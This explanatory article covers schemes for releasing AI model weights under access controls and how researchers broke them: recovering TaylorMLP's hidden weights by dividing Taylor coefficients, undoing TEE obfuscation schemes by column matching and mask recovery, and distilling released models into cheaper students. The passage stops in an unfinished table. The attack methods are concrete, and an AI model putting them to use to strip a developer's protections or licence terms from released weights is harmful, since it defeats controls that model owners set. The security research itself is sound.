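# Distilling and compressing released AI models to get round access controls, and whether security can be defined by cost

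## What is an access-controlled released model, and what would count as breaking it?

An access-controlled released model is an AI model, usually a language model, that a developer lets other people run on their own machines, but in a form that limits who can use it, how efficiently, or on what scale. This is a middle course between keeping the model on the developer's servers and answering questions over the internet, and publishing it outright. Since 2024 a few research groups have proposed ways of making such a release, and others have tried to define when one is secure. The definitions face a difficulty that is rare elsewhere in computer security, because someone who holds the released model can often get round the controls by building another that behaves much the same but uses less computing power per answer than an honest user needs.

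### Weights and the cost of an answer

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training the model on a huge body of text. Running the trained model on a question is called inference. The model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and in the simplest designs it uses every weight to compute each token.

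That makes the cost easy to estimate. For a model of this simple kind, on a single chip and with short questions, Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the chip time per token as the larger of two quantities:

- p·N / (b·B), the time to read the weights from memory
- 2·N / C, the time to do the arithmetic

Here N is the number of parameters, p the number of bytes each one takes up, b the number of requests the chip handles at once, B the number of bytes it can read per second and C the number of operations it can perform per second. With 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, generating a token requires reading 140 billion bytes and performing 140 billion operations. When someone runs the model alone (b = 1), most of the time goes to reading memory. A company with hundreds of simultaneous users shares each read among them, so most of its time goes to arithmetic.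 The cost of an answer therefore depends on how many requests are handled at once.

The same two expressions show where savings can come from. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, which lowers N. Quantisation stores and computes a model's numbers in fewer bits, say four instead of sixteen, which lowers p. Developers routinely do both to their own models.

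### Between an API and open weights

A developer who keeps a model's weights private can sell access through an API, a connection over which customers send questions and get answers. Every question passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can charge by the token, identify customers, block some uses and withdraw a faulty model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model with private weights and one with published weights. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the earlier version. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published the weights, and people were downloading the model more than three million times a month. A developer can release a safety filter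 with open weights, but anyone who has the model can trivially switch it off.

The API also has drawbacks for the customer. In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) point out that a hospital using one must send patient data to an outside company, which can also filter the questions, alter the answers or replace the model without asking. Model owners also face economic pressure to move computation off their secure servers and onto devices they do not control, according to *SLIP-SEC*, by Jain, Lokam and colleagues at Microsoft (2025).

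Developers also have a commercial reason to control access to released models. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average on Epoch AI's capability index, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), so weights that a developer gives away can be worth a lot of money. Several Chinese developers have begun to put conditions on them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026, is free to download and modify, but a company that sells model hosting needs a separate agreement once its group's revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Alibaba and MiniMax have set similar thresholds for their flagship models. These thresholds are crude. 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the new licences, notes that a start-up that earns $19 million entirely from hosting models owes nothing, while a large cloud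 company that has just started offering K3 may need a contract immediately.

Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of the revenue from hosting K3. How to audit the number of tokens was still unsettled at the start of September, according to 中国新闻周刊's *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账”* (2026). Auditing is awkward because the tokens are generated on the hosting companies' computers. A contract gives a developer some protection against a large company with lawyers and a reputation, but very little against an anonymous user with a rented chip. A developer in this position would like to release a file that people can run privately on their own machines and that still enforces the terms.

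### The five algorithms of a weight release scheme

A weight release scheme is a method that transforms a model's weights before release so that people can run the model but not use it freely. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, describe any such scheme as five algorithms, each of which may involve randomness:

- Train(D) → W. Ordinary training: a dataset D goes in and the original weights W come out.
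- Run(W, x) → y. Ordinary inference with the original weights on a question x.
- KGen() → (sk, pk). Key generation, which produces a secret key for the developer and a public key for users. Many schemes need no keys, and then both are empty.
- Release(sk, W) → W′. The transformation itself, from the original weights to the released ones.
- Run′(pk, W′, x) → y′. What the user does with the released weights. Running the model this way, as its developer intended, is honest inference.

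A scheme is *correct* if y′ is the same as y. Inference is partly random, so "the same" cannot mean identical. Yang and colleagues treat a and b as the same, written Same(a, b), when the distance between them, Dist(a, b), is no greater than a small threshold. They leave the distance measure and the threshold to whoever applies the definition. This choice matters because an imperfect imitation that fails under a strict threshold can count as a successful attack under a looser one.

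Some schemes restrict use by making Run′ slow. TaylorMLP (2024) made the released model up to eight times slower so that the free version would not compete with the authorised one. Other schemes require users to have permission.

### Why a bare permission check fails

In the permission design that Cheng and colleagues propose, the user computes h(x), a short code bound to the question x, and sends it to the owner. If the owner approves (after payment, for instance), the owner uses a secret key to turn h(x) into a permission token p, valid for that question only. The released model takes the pair (x, p) and should give a good answer only if the token is valid. With a suitable h, the owner never sees the question. The five-algorithm syntax has no separate input for a token, but one can treat the pair as the input to Run′.

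The obvious way to build this is to wrap the original model M in a test:

- if Verify(h(x), p) is true, output M(x)
- otherwise, output nothing

Verify checks a digital signature, a string that only the holder of the secret key can produce but anyone can check. This works well on the developer's server but fails on the user's machine, because the user holds the code. An attacker can delete the line containing the test and run M(x) on any input. A stronger signature would not prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to forge one.

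Cheng and colleagues conclude that the check has to be so entangled with the model's computation that removing it ruins the model. Nobody has a practical way to guarantee that. One option in theory is cryptographic obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but hides how. Jain and colleagues cite an estimate that the logical AND of 32 bits, one of the simplest functions, would take 23.5 minutes to obfuscate, 11.6 gigabytes to store and 77 seconds to evaluate. Another option is to compute on encrypted weights, which Cheng and colleagues say often takes a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much computation as normal. A third is to run the sensitive part of the model inside a sealed region of the processor, which requires trusting the chip's manufacturer.

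Even perfect obfuscation would leave the program's answers exposed. A user with valid tokens can collect questions and answers and train a student model on them without looking inside the program.

### Four things an attacker might want

So "breaking" a release can mean several things, and the literature has a separate test for each.

The attacker succeeds most completely by recovering the weights, which means starting from W′ and producing some W* that matches W to within the threshold. The developer might then as well have published the original. Yang and colleagues regard resistance to this attack as too weak a guarantee to be useful in practice, since many attacks never need the original weights. Testing for it is mainly useful for ruling out schemes, because a scheme that fails has very little left to protect.

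An attacker may instead want any procedure that gives the same answers as Run′ with less computation. This is the goal that matters for a scheme that works by slowing people down, and W is irrelevant to it. Yang and colleagues give quantisation of the released weights as an example.

Under a permission scheme, an attacker's natural goal is a free-standing copy, a model M′ that needs no tokens. Cheng and colleagues test for one by drawing a question for which the attacker has not already obtained an authorised answer, and checking whether M′ answers it as the original model M would, within a tolerance. The test ignores how much compute M′ uses, so a copy ten times slower than M still counts as a break. Halving the compute needed to run M is not a break if every question still requires a token.

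The last goal is a model that is merely good enough. Jain and colleagues, who study models split between a trusted and an untrusted machine, have a definition that fits. They define a model's *risk* as its average loss on its intended task, measured against the correct answers, and call one model an ε-approximation of another if its risk is at most (1 + ε) times as large. Suppose the released model gets 10% of questions wrong and ε is 0.2. A student model may then get 12% wrong, and if its mistakes fall on different questions, the two models disagree on 22% of all questions. A test that demands matching answers would count every disagreement as a failure, though a customer choosing between the models might hardly notice the difference.

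This last goal is the one a commercial rival or a misuser most plausibly has, and it is the hardest to rule out. Distillation suits it well because the attacker incurs a *preparation cost* once, to build the student, and then a *running cost* for each answer, which can be far below the cost of honest inference.

### Games, advantage and the size of the attacker

Cryptographers state goals like these as games. In the account that Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, gives, an adversary plays against a neutral party called the challenger, and a system is secure if every efficient adversary's chance of winning is very close to some target, such as the chance of winning by luck. For public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt but only the key's owner can decrypt, the game runs as follows:

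1. The challenger generates a key pair and gives the adversary the public key.
2. The adversary picks two messages, m₀ and m₁.
3. The challenger tosses a coin, encrypts one of the two accordingly, and hands over the result.
4. The adversary guesses which message it was.

Guessing blindly wins half the time, so the adversary's *advantage* is the distance between its probability of winning and 1/2. An adversary that is right 51% of the time has an advantage of 0.01. A secure scheme has to include fresh randomness in each encryption. If encrypting a message always gave the same result, the adversary could encrypt m₀ itself, compare the result with the ciphertext it was given, and win every time.

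The game for weight recovery has the same structure. The challenger runs Train, KGen and Release and gives the adversary pk and W′, and the adversary wins by producing the original weights. The chance of guessing billions of weights by luck is almost zero, so the target probability is set to zero and the advantage is the probability of winning.

"Efficient" and "very close" have technical meanings. Both refer to a security parameter n, which the designer increases for more security, usually making keys longer and operation slower. An adversary is efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰⁰, up to constants. An advantage is *negligible* if, for every c, it eventually drops below 1/n^c as n grows. In *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, Boneh and Shoup (2017) give 2⁻ⁿ as an example of a negligible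 quantity and 1/n¹⁰⁰ as one that is not. These definitions fit a released model rather loosely, since it is a single object of fixed size with no adjustable security parameter. Yang and colleagues treat the parameter as implicit in the scheme, for instance in the size of the model.

These definitions deliberately allow the attacker far more computation than the honest user. Boneh and Shoup suggest 10,000 computers running for ten years as an upper limit for a determined and wealthy adversary, while an honest user encrypts at perhaps 10 to 100 processor cycles per byte. For a thousand-byte message on an ordinary three-gigahertz processor, that gives the attacker roughly 10¹⁷ times the honest user's effort. *Fine-Grained Cryptography* (Vasudevan, 2018) describes the same gap in terms of polynomials. Honest parties may need time proportional to n, and the scheme must still hold against an attacker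 who takes time proportional to n¹⁰⁰. Even in fine-grained cryptography, which narrows this gap on purpose, honest users use fewer resources than the attackers they guard against, according to the paper of the same title by Degwekar, Vaikuntanathan and Vasudevan.

Yang and colleagues note that an attacker allowed any polynomial amount of time can distil a released model into one that takes less computation to run. A definition that allows such attackers, and counts producing answers with less computation as a break, would therefore treat almost every scheme as broken. To avoid this, they admit only attackers who use less computation than one honest inference. Jain and colleagues mention a much higher limit in a footnote, under which an attacker counts as efficient if it uses significantly less computation than retraining the model from scratch. Distillation takes more computation than a single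 answer and usually far less than the original training, so the higher limit allows it and the lower one excludes it.

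## What happened to a scheme that released weights in a deliberately slow form?

*Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) proposed TaylorMLP, which releases weights in a deliberately slow form, as a sort of free trial. A user could test the slow version on private data, then apply to the developer for the original weights, which would come with a contract. For this to work, the slow version has to give the same answers as the original, and users must be unable to turn it back into the fast one. The answers matched, but in 2025 Yang and colleagues converted six models to TaylorMLP form and then recovered nearly all the hidden weights, for 22 cents or less per model.

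### How TaylorMLP slows a model down

Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, and MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work on each token separately. An MLP layer multiplies its input by a matrix V to get a list of numbers z, adds a list of constants b, passes each result through a fixed curve called the activation function (Act), and multiplies by a second matrix W. Its i-th output is:

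- yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · Act(zⱼ + bⱼ) + cᵢ

The developer keeps W, b and c secret and releases V. To let people run the layer anyway, TaylorMLP uses a Taylor series, which approximates a smooth curve near a chosen point from the curve's derivatives at that point. Call the chosen point s, write Act⁽ⁿ⁾ for the n-th derivative, and leave out the indices i and j:

- Act(z + b) ≈ Σₙ [Act⁽ⁿ⁾(s + b) / n!] · (z − s)ⁿ, for n from 0 to N

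N is now the highest power in the series, not the number of parameters. The developer multiplies each term by the secret weight and releases only the products:

- Θₙ = W · Act⁽ⁿ⁾(s + b) / n!

The constant c goes into the n = 0 products. A user who has s and the Θs can add up Θₙ · (z − s)ⁿ and get almost the same output as before, without seeing W or b.

The scheme makes the model larger and increases the arithmetic it requires, because each hidden weight becomes N + 1 coefficients. Wang and colleagues hid 1.31 billion of the about 8 billion weights in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. At N = 8, this increases the model from 8 billion numbers to more than 18 billion.

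They could not hide everything, because the approximation is good only near s. They set s to the middle of the range that z covered in a large sample of text, and in each layer they hid the 10,000 columns of W, out of 14,336, for which that range was narrowest. Their paper states that the series converges to the right answer for any input as N grows. That is wrong for SiLU, the activation function in Llama models, whose series converges only within a limited distance of s. In practice the choice of columns seems to have kept the problem away, as their results for Llama-3-8B show:

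| Version | Seconds per token | Slowdown | Average accuracy on four question-answering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.031 | 1 | 44.0% |
| N = 0 | 0.036 | 1.16 | 20.7% |
| N = 2 | 0.068 | 2.19 | 43.4% |
| N = 4 | 0.134 | 4.32 | 44.0% |
| N = 8 | 0.324 | 10.45 | 44.1% |

The developer is supposed to control the speed by choosing N, but users don't have to compute all the terms. The coefficients for n = 0, 1 and 2 are the same whatever N the developer picked, so someone with the N = 8 release can skip the later terms and run it about 2.2 times slower than the original instead of 10.45 times, losing 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. The developer can therefore impose at most the slowdown at which the answers become good enough for the user.

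### Two attackers who were bound to fail

Wang and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether users could rebuild the hidden weights. In both, they filled the hidden part of the model with random numbers, kept the other weights, and tried to repair the model by training it.

One experiment distilled the original Llama-3-8B (the teacher) into the damaged copy (the student), using text from C4, a large collection of web pages. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On Wikipedia articles, the original had a perplexity of 12.72, TaylorMLP at N = 8 had 12.75, and the student had 256.62 (the figure in the paper's table; its text has 265.62). When asked to fill in missing words in a passage, the student repeatedly output "addCriterion".

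In the other experiment, they trained damaged copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Phi-2, on questions from the four tests. Average accuracy was 7.8% for Mistral-7B, against 46.1% for the original, and 9.8% for Phi-2, against 38.8% for the original.

The TaylorMLP paper concludes that the method prevents reconstruction, but its experiments can't support that. The student model started with 1.31 billion random weights and saw 35,600 documents once, in batches of 64, which comes to about 560 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 0.00001, a value people normally use for small adjustments to a model that already works. The paper gives results only for this setting, so it doesn't show whether reconstruction would have worked with ten times the data or a higher learning rate.

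Another reason to doubt the scores in the question-answering experiment is that two of them are far below chance. Two of the four tests, MMLU and OpenbookQA, offer four options per question, so guessing earns about 25%, but the retrained Mistral-7B got 12% and 2%. Scores this low suggest that something went wrong in the training or the scoring, so they are little evidence of how well the scheme protects the weights.

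A more basic problem is that both attackers discarded the coefficients. They would have done exactly as badly if the developer had deleted the hidden weights and released nothing in their place. The experiments therefore measured how hard it is to rebuild a sixth of a language model from a small amount of text. They did not test whether W can be recovered from the Θs, which is the one thing a user of TaylorMLP needs to know.

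This difficulty arises whenever security is tested by experiment. A claim that a scheme is secure covers every attacker within some budget, including those who have read the paper and designed their attack around it. One successful attack refutes the claim, but a failed attack is evidence for it only if the attacker was skilled, had the relevant information and tried hard. Inventors testing their own schemes have little reason to attack them that thoroughly.

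### Dividing out the secret

Yang and colleagues started from the coefficients. For any one weight, the products for n = 1 and n = 2 are:

- Θ₁ = W · Act′(s + b)
- Θ₂ = W · Act″(s + b) / 2

Dividing one by the other cancels W:

- Θ₁ / (2 · Θ₂) = Act′(s + b) / Act″(s + b)

The attacker can calculate the left side, and the right side is a known function of a single unknown, s + b. The attacker can therefore solve for s + b with standard numerical methods and then compute W = Θ₁ / Act′(s + b). The same method works for any two values of n.

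Suppose the activation function is SiLU, which is x / (1 + e⁻ˣ), the secret weight is 0.3, and s + b is 0.5. The developer releases Θ₁ = 0.2220 and Θ₂ = 0.0662. The attacker computes Θ₁ / (2Θ₂) = 0.2220 / 0.1324, or about 1.68, and finds that SiLU′ / SiLU″ has that value at 0.5 and roughly −3.85. The coefficient for n = 3 rules out −3.85. SiLU′(0.5) is 0.740, so the weight is 0.2220 / 0.740 = 0.3.

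The attacker has far more equations than necessary, because all the weights in a column of W share the same s + b, and Llama-3-8B has 4,096 weights in each column. Raising N to slow honest users down further gives the attacker still more equations. Models in the Llama family have no b in their MLP layers, so s + b is just s, which every user has. The attacker can therefore recover each weight with a single division.

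Yang and colleagues ran the attack on a desktop computer with 20 processor cores and no GPU (the kind of chip that normally runs language models). They estimated the cost from the price of renting a similar machine, about $1.44 an hour.

| Model | Hidden weights | Share recovered | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 28 million | 99.99% | 20 s | $0.01 |
| OPT-1.3B | 403 million | 99.76% | 117 s | $0.05 |
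| OPT-2.7B | 839 million | 99.82% | 188 s | $0.07 |
| OPT-6.7B | 2.1 billion | 99.88% | 418 s | $0.17 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.4 billion | 100% | 319 s | $0.13 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2.8 billion | 100% | 571 s | $0.22 |

They counted a weight as recovered if their estimate was within 1% of the true value. Most of the misses happened where the ratio of derivatives changes so sharply that rounding errors overwhelm it. They did not attack the three models in the TaylorMLP paper or report how well the rebuilt models answered questions. Neither gap casts much doubt on the attack, since the algebra doesn't depend on the model and a network with every weight within 1% of the original should behave much like it.

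The attack soon saves more time than it takes. At N = 8, the slow Llama-3-8B takes an extra 0.29 seconds per token, so a user who spent 319 seconds recovering a model of similar size would make up the time after about 1,100 tokens, or a page or two of text. This comparison is rough because the recovery ran on a much cheaper machine. Yang and colleagues infer that TaylorMLP also fails their test for efficient inference, though the recovery alone takes longer than generating one short answer.

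A user who only wants speed doesn't need W. Leaving the constants c aside, the formula for Θₙ implies that, within a column, the coefficients for each n are the same multiple of those for n = 1 in every row. A user can calculate these multiples from one row, combine all the powers of (z − s) into one number per column, and then do a single matrix multiplication with the Θ₁s. This takes about as much arithmetic as the original layer and gives the same output as the slow one.

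### Hiding the key in secure hardware

TaylorMLP has no secret key, so a user holds everything needed to undo it. Most other schemes for hiding weights on a user's device keep a key in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed region of the processor that even the device's owner cannot read. Running the whole model inside the TEE would hide the weights too, but it is slow because on most devices a TEE cannot use the GPU. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports an average delay of 112 times normal for this approach, against 1.49 times for its own scheme, which does the heavy computation outside the TEE.

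The schemes that do this share a three-step procedure:

1. The developer or the TEE disguises the weight matrix W and gives the disguised version to the GPU.
2. The GPU multiplies the input by the disguised matrix.
3. The TEE uses its key to turn the result into what W would have given, and carries out the small remaining operations itself.

Undoing the disguise has to take much less computation than multiplying by W, or the TEE might as well do the whole multiplication itself, so designers can use only very simple disguises. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that seven published schemes use only four operations, and that any combination of them that takes little enough computation to undo has the form (W + S + L) · D · Π. S changes a few entries, L is a low-rank mask (a matrix built from a handful of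 vectors), D rescales the columns and Π shuffles them.

Shuffling and rescaling hide very little. If a column is (3, 4) and the scheme halves it, the result (1.5, 2) still points in the same direction. Companies usually make a private model by fine-tuning a public one, which means training it further on their own data. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Game of Arrows* that fine-tuning barely changes the columns' directions. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle, a private column was on average 0.0006 from the public column it came from and 0.80 from the next closest. So an attacker can match each disguised column to its public original, undo the shuffle, estimate the scaling from the lengths, and correct remaining errors by training on a little data. The resulting copies scored 1.67 times as high as those of an attacker who never saw the disguised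 weights, compared with 1.70 times when the weights were not disguised.

Wang, Dong and colleagues broke five schemes this way and proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which also adds a multiple of one secret vector to every column. They argued that undoing ArrowCloak amounts to learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random mistakes, which cryptographers believe is hard. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, point out that a security proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. Writing ArrowCloak in the notation of that problem doesn't show this.

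They then broke it. Every column contains a multiple of the same vector, so that vector's direction dominates the disguised matrix, and a standard decomposition finds it. Once the attacker removes it, the columns match their public originals again. For BERT-base, a small language model that Liu and colleagues had trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones, the attack took 11.5 seconds and needed no training data or queries to the protected model. The copy agreed with the original on 99.5% of test inputs.

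Zhou and colleagues built an attack on the general form, which covers all four operations at once, and tested it on disguises including those of LoRO and ArrowCloak. Their copies averaged between 90.3% and 90.6% accuracy on the published schemes. An attacker with the plain weights averaged 91.1%, and one with only the public model and the same small amount of task data averaged 62.5%.

| Scheme | Disguise | Broken by |
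|---|---|---|
| SOTER (2022) | Rescales | Wang, Dong and colleagues |
| ShadowNet (2023) | Shuffles, rescales and adds a mask | Wang, Dong and colleagues |
| Tempo (2024) | Shuffles and rescales | Wang, Dong and colleagues |
| TransLinkGuard (2024) | Shuffles | Wang, Dong and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues |
| TSQP (2025) | Rescales | Wang, Dong and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues |
| NNSplitter (2023) | Changes a few entries | Zhou and colleagues |
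| LoRO (2025) | Adds a low-rank mask | Zhou and colleagues |
| ArrowCloak (2025) | Shuffles, rescales and adds a low-rank mask | Liu and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues |

All these attacks need the public model that the private one was built from, and they were tested on language models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters. Column matching would not work against a developer who trained from scratch and published nothing. But *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack that needs no public model. In the TransLinkGuard-type system it studied, the TEE adds a random mask to the numbers it sends to the GPU and later subtracts the mask's effect. Calculating that effect means multiplying the mask by the weight matrix, which is the work the TEE is meant to avoid. To save time, the TEE prepares a few masks in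 advance, ten for example, and mixes them in random proportions. An attacker can feed in zeros so that only the masks come out, learn the ten directions they occupy, and filter those directions out of the other masked data. Recovering one layer's secrets in Llama-3-8B took about six minutes, so all 32 layers would take a little over three hours.

Fresh masks would stop this attack, but they also remove the speed-up that was the reason for using the disguise. With them, the first token took 187 seconds to appear instead of 3.6. Liu and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to repair ArrowCloak by adding more secret vectors. With 64 vectors, the copy still agreed with the original 95.5% of the time. With 512, it agreed 48% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would, but the TEE then had to do as much arithmetic to remove the disguise as it would to run the protected layers itself.

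New schemes keep appearing. Zhou and colleagues proposed one that mixes columns and rows together, and under their attack the copies fell to 62.2%, no better than having only the public model. But they did not adapt the attack, which was designed for older schemes, and they say they do not claim general security. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues) describes existing schemes as either slow or insecure and offers another. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the most revealing of the newly trained parts inside the TEE. *MirageNet* (2026) combines disguised weights on the GPU with keys in the TEE, and *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses TrustZone, the TEE found in phones with Arm processors. The attacks described here were not tried on the last four schemes.

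Wang, Dong and colleagues treat full protection inside the TEE as the best any scheme of this kind can achieve, and even then the model can be distilled.

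## How does distillation turn a released model into a cheaper one?

Distillation, which needs only a model's outputs, has three steps:

1. Choose inputs, such as ordinary web text or questions from one particular task.
2. Run the teacher on them and store its outputs.
3. Train the student until its outputs on the same inputs are similar.

These steps make up the preparation cost, and the student then runs without the teacher. The student's quality depends partly on how much of the teacher's output the attacker can see.

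### Soft targets

At each position in a text, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training compares these probabilities with the single token that actually came next. In distillation the target can be the teacher's whole list of probabilities, known as soft targets. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the loss at one position as:

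- Loss = −τ² · Σₐ softmax(z_T / τ)ₐ · log softmax(z_S / τ)ₐ

The sum runs over all tokens a, and z_T and z_S are the teacher's and student's scores. A temperature τ above 1 flattens both sets of probabilities, which gives unlikely tokens more influence. The factor τ² keeps the updates about the same size. Developers often mix in some of the ordinary loss.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The teacher's scores are 5, 3 and 1, and the student's are 3, 3 and 1.

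| Token | Teacher, τ = 1 | Teacher, τ = 2 | Student, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.468 |
| Sydney | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.468 |
| Melbourne | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.063 |

At τ = 1 the loss is 0.79, and it would be 0.44 if the student matched the teacher exactly. An update moves each of the student's scores in proportion to the gap between the teacher's probability for that token and the student's. This one position therefore changes the scores of all three tokens. Canberra's score goes up by 0.40 units, Sydney's down by 0.35 and Melbourne's down by 0.05.

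An attacker who has only the teacher's text sees one token, drawn at random from those probabilities. About 12% of the time that token will be Sydney, and training on it pushes the student the wrong way. Over many samples, the average update is the same as with soft targets, but the student needs more text for the noise to cancel out.

Full probabilities also contain some noise. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers and students over the whole vocabulary and found that much of the difference came from common tokens such as "the" in places where they made no sense. Both models gave these tokens tiny probabilities, and training can be wasted on matching them. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at τ = 1, which doesn't amplify such differences.

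### Grading the student's own text

A student that has learned only from the teacher's text has practised continuing good answers. When it runs alone it has to continue its own, including the mistakes. On-policy distillation removes this mismatch, as *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) explains, by training the student on text that it wrote itself. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes how probable it would have found each token, and the student receives a reward for each one. In the version that *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes, the reward is:

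- log p_T(token) − log p_S(token)

If the student in the example writes "Sydney", its reward is log(0.117 / 0.468), or −1.38. "Canberra" earns +0.62. The variant that needs the least compute grades only the token the student wrote. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes comparing the two models on the student's k most probable tokens, or on the whole vocabulary, which takes more compute but gives the student more information. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) extends the method across model families, so the two models don't have to split text into tokens in the same way.

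The teacher's scores can be unreliable, though. Zhan and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, wrote to the same questions. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, the loss favoured the wrong answer on 36% of questions in one maths set and 60% in SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the SuperGPQA figure was slightly worse, at 66%.

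A student can also learn from the teacher's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next. *OPRD* (2026) combines this with on-policy training, so the student learns to match the teacher's activations on text that the student generated.

### What holding the weights adds

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), companies distilling their own models can use probabilities and activations, while outsiders often see only a model's outputs. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, add that many API providers have restricted access to token probabilities, limit the number of queries and look for suspicious patterns. Users of a released model are in nearly the same position as the company that made it.

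| The student learns from | Through an API | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text | Yes, within limits | Yes |
| Full output probabilities | Rarely | Yes |
| The teacher's grades on the student's text | Rarely | Yes |
| Internal activations | No | Yes |

Holding the weights can even help an attacker find inputs. *Undistillable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work on image classifiers in which attackers had none of the original images. They started with random noise and worked backwards through the network to adjust it until the teacher responded as it would to a real image.

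The biggest advantage of having the weights may be that the student can start as a pruned copy of the teacher. Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least, and distillation then helps the smaller network recover lost performance. To make the Minitron models, Muralidharan and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) ran a small sample of text through a 15-billion-parameter model, ranked its components by how strongly they responded, cut the model down to 8 and 4 billion parameters, and retrained each version on the original's output probabilities. Each needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than a model of the same size trained from scratch. An API customer can't do this because they don't have the teacher's weights.

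### What a student costs

If the teacher already exists, the preparation cost has two main parts. With the usual approximation of two operations per parameter per token, and three times that for training, it comes to:

- 6 · N_S · D + 2 · N_T · D

N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, and D is the number of training tokens. Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact count because the approximation is poor for small models. Distilling a 70-billion-parameter model into a 7-billion-parameter one on 100 billion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²² operations, more than three-quarters of them to run the teacher. Training the teacher on 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 350 times as many operations.

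In this example, a scheme that made the teacher ten times more expensive to run would raise the preparation cost about eightfold, but it would not change the cost of running the finished student.

Busbridge and colleagues measured what a given amount of distillation buys. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens (far more than in the TaylorMLP paper's distillation test), and fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss to within about 1%:

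- L_S = L_T + g · (A / N_S^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the student's and the teacher's average losses on new text. A, B, α, β and γ are constants, and g depends on the teacher's loss and on how well the student would have done with ordinary training. The teacher's size affects the student only through L_T, so a small teacher is as useful as a large one with the same loss, and is cheaper to run.

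A stronger teacher produces a better student only up to a point. Beyond that, the student gets worse because the teacher's predictions become too hard for it to imitate. This *capacity gap* means an attacker who wants a very small model may get a better one by using a weaker teacher than by using the best one available.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training catches up with distillation if the student gets enough data, and that training a teacher just to distil it once is never worthwhile. Distillation is worthwhile when the student's training budget is moderate and someone else has already trained the teacher, as is the case for anyone who downloads a released model.

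### How close students get

The best-known example needed only sampled text. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used its reasoning model R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples, and fine-tuned six smaller open models on them. The DeepSeek-R1 paper (2025) reports these scores, in per cent, on competition maths (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench):

| Model | Parameters | Maths | Science | Programming |
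|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the 32-billion-parameter student needs nearly as much arithmetic, but it takes up only about a twentieth of the memory. The 7-billion-parameter student also cuts the arithmetic to about a fifth of R1's, but it loses much more of R1's ability than the larger student does, especially in programming.

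Whether the 32-billion-parameter student counts as a successful copy depends on the tolerance, ε. It gets 27.4% of the maths problems wrong and R1 gets 20.2% wrong, so its risk, as Jain and colleagues use the term, is 1.36 times R1's. It is therefore an ε-approximation of R1 on this test if ε is at least 0.36. For the 7-billion-parameter student, ε would have to be about 1.2.

Results from 2026 show how much the method matters. Zhan and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B, and Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, into Gemma-3-4B. These are the percentages of correct answers on a set of maths problems and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge:

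| Model | Qwen, maths | Qwen, MMLU-Pro | Gemma, maths | Gemma, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
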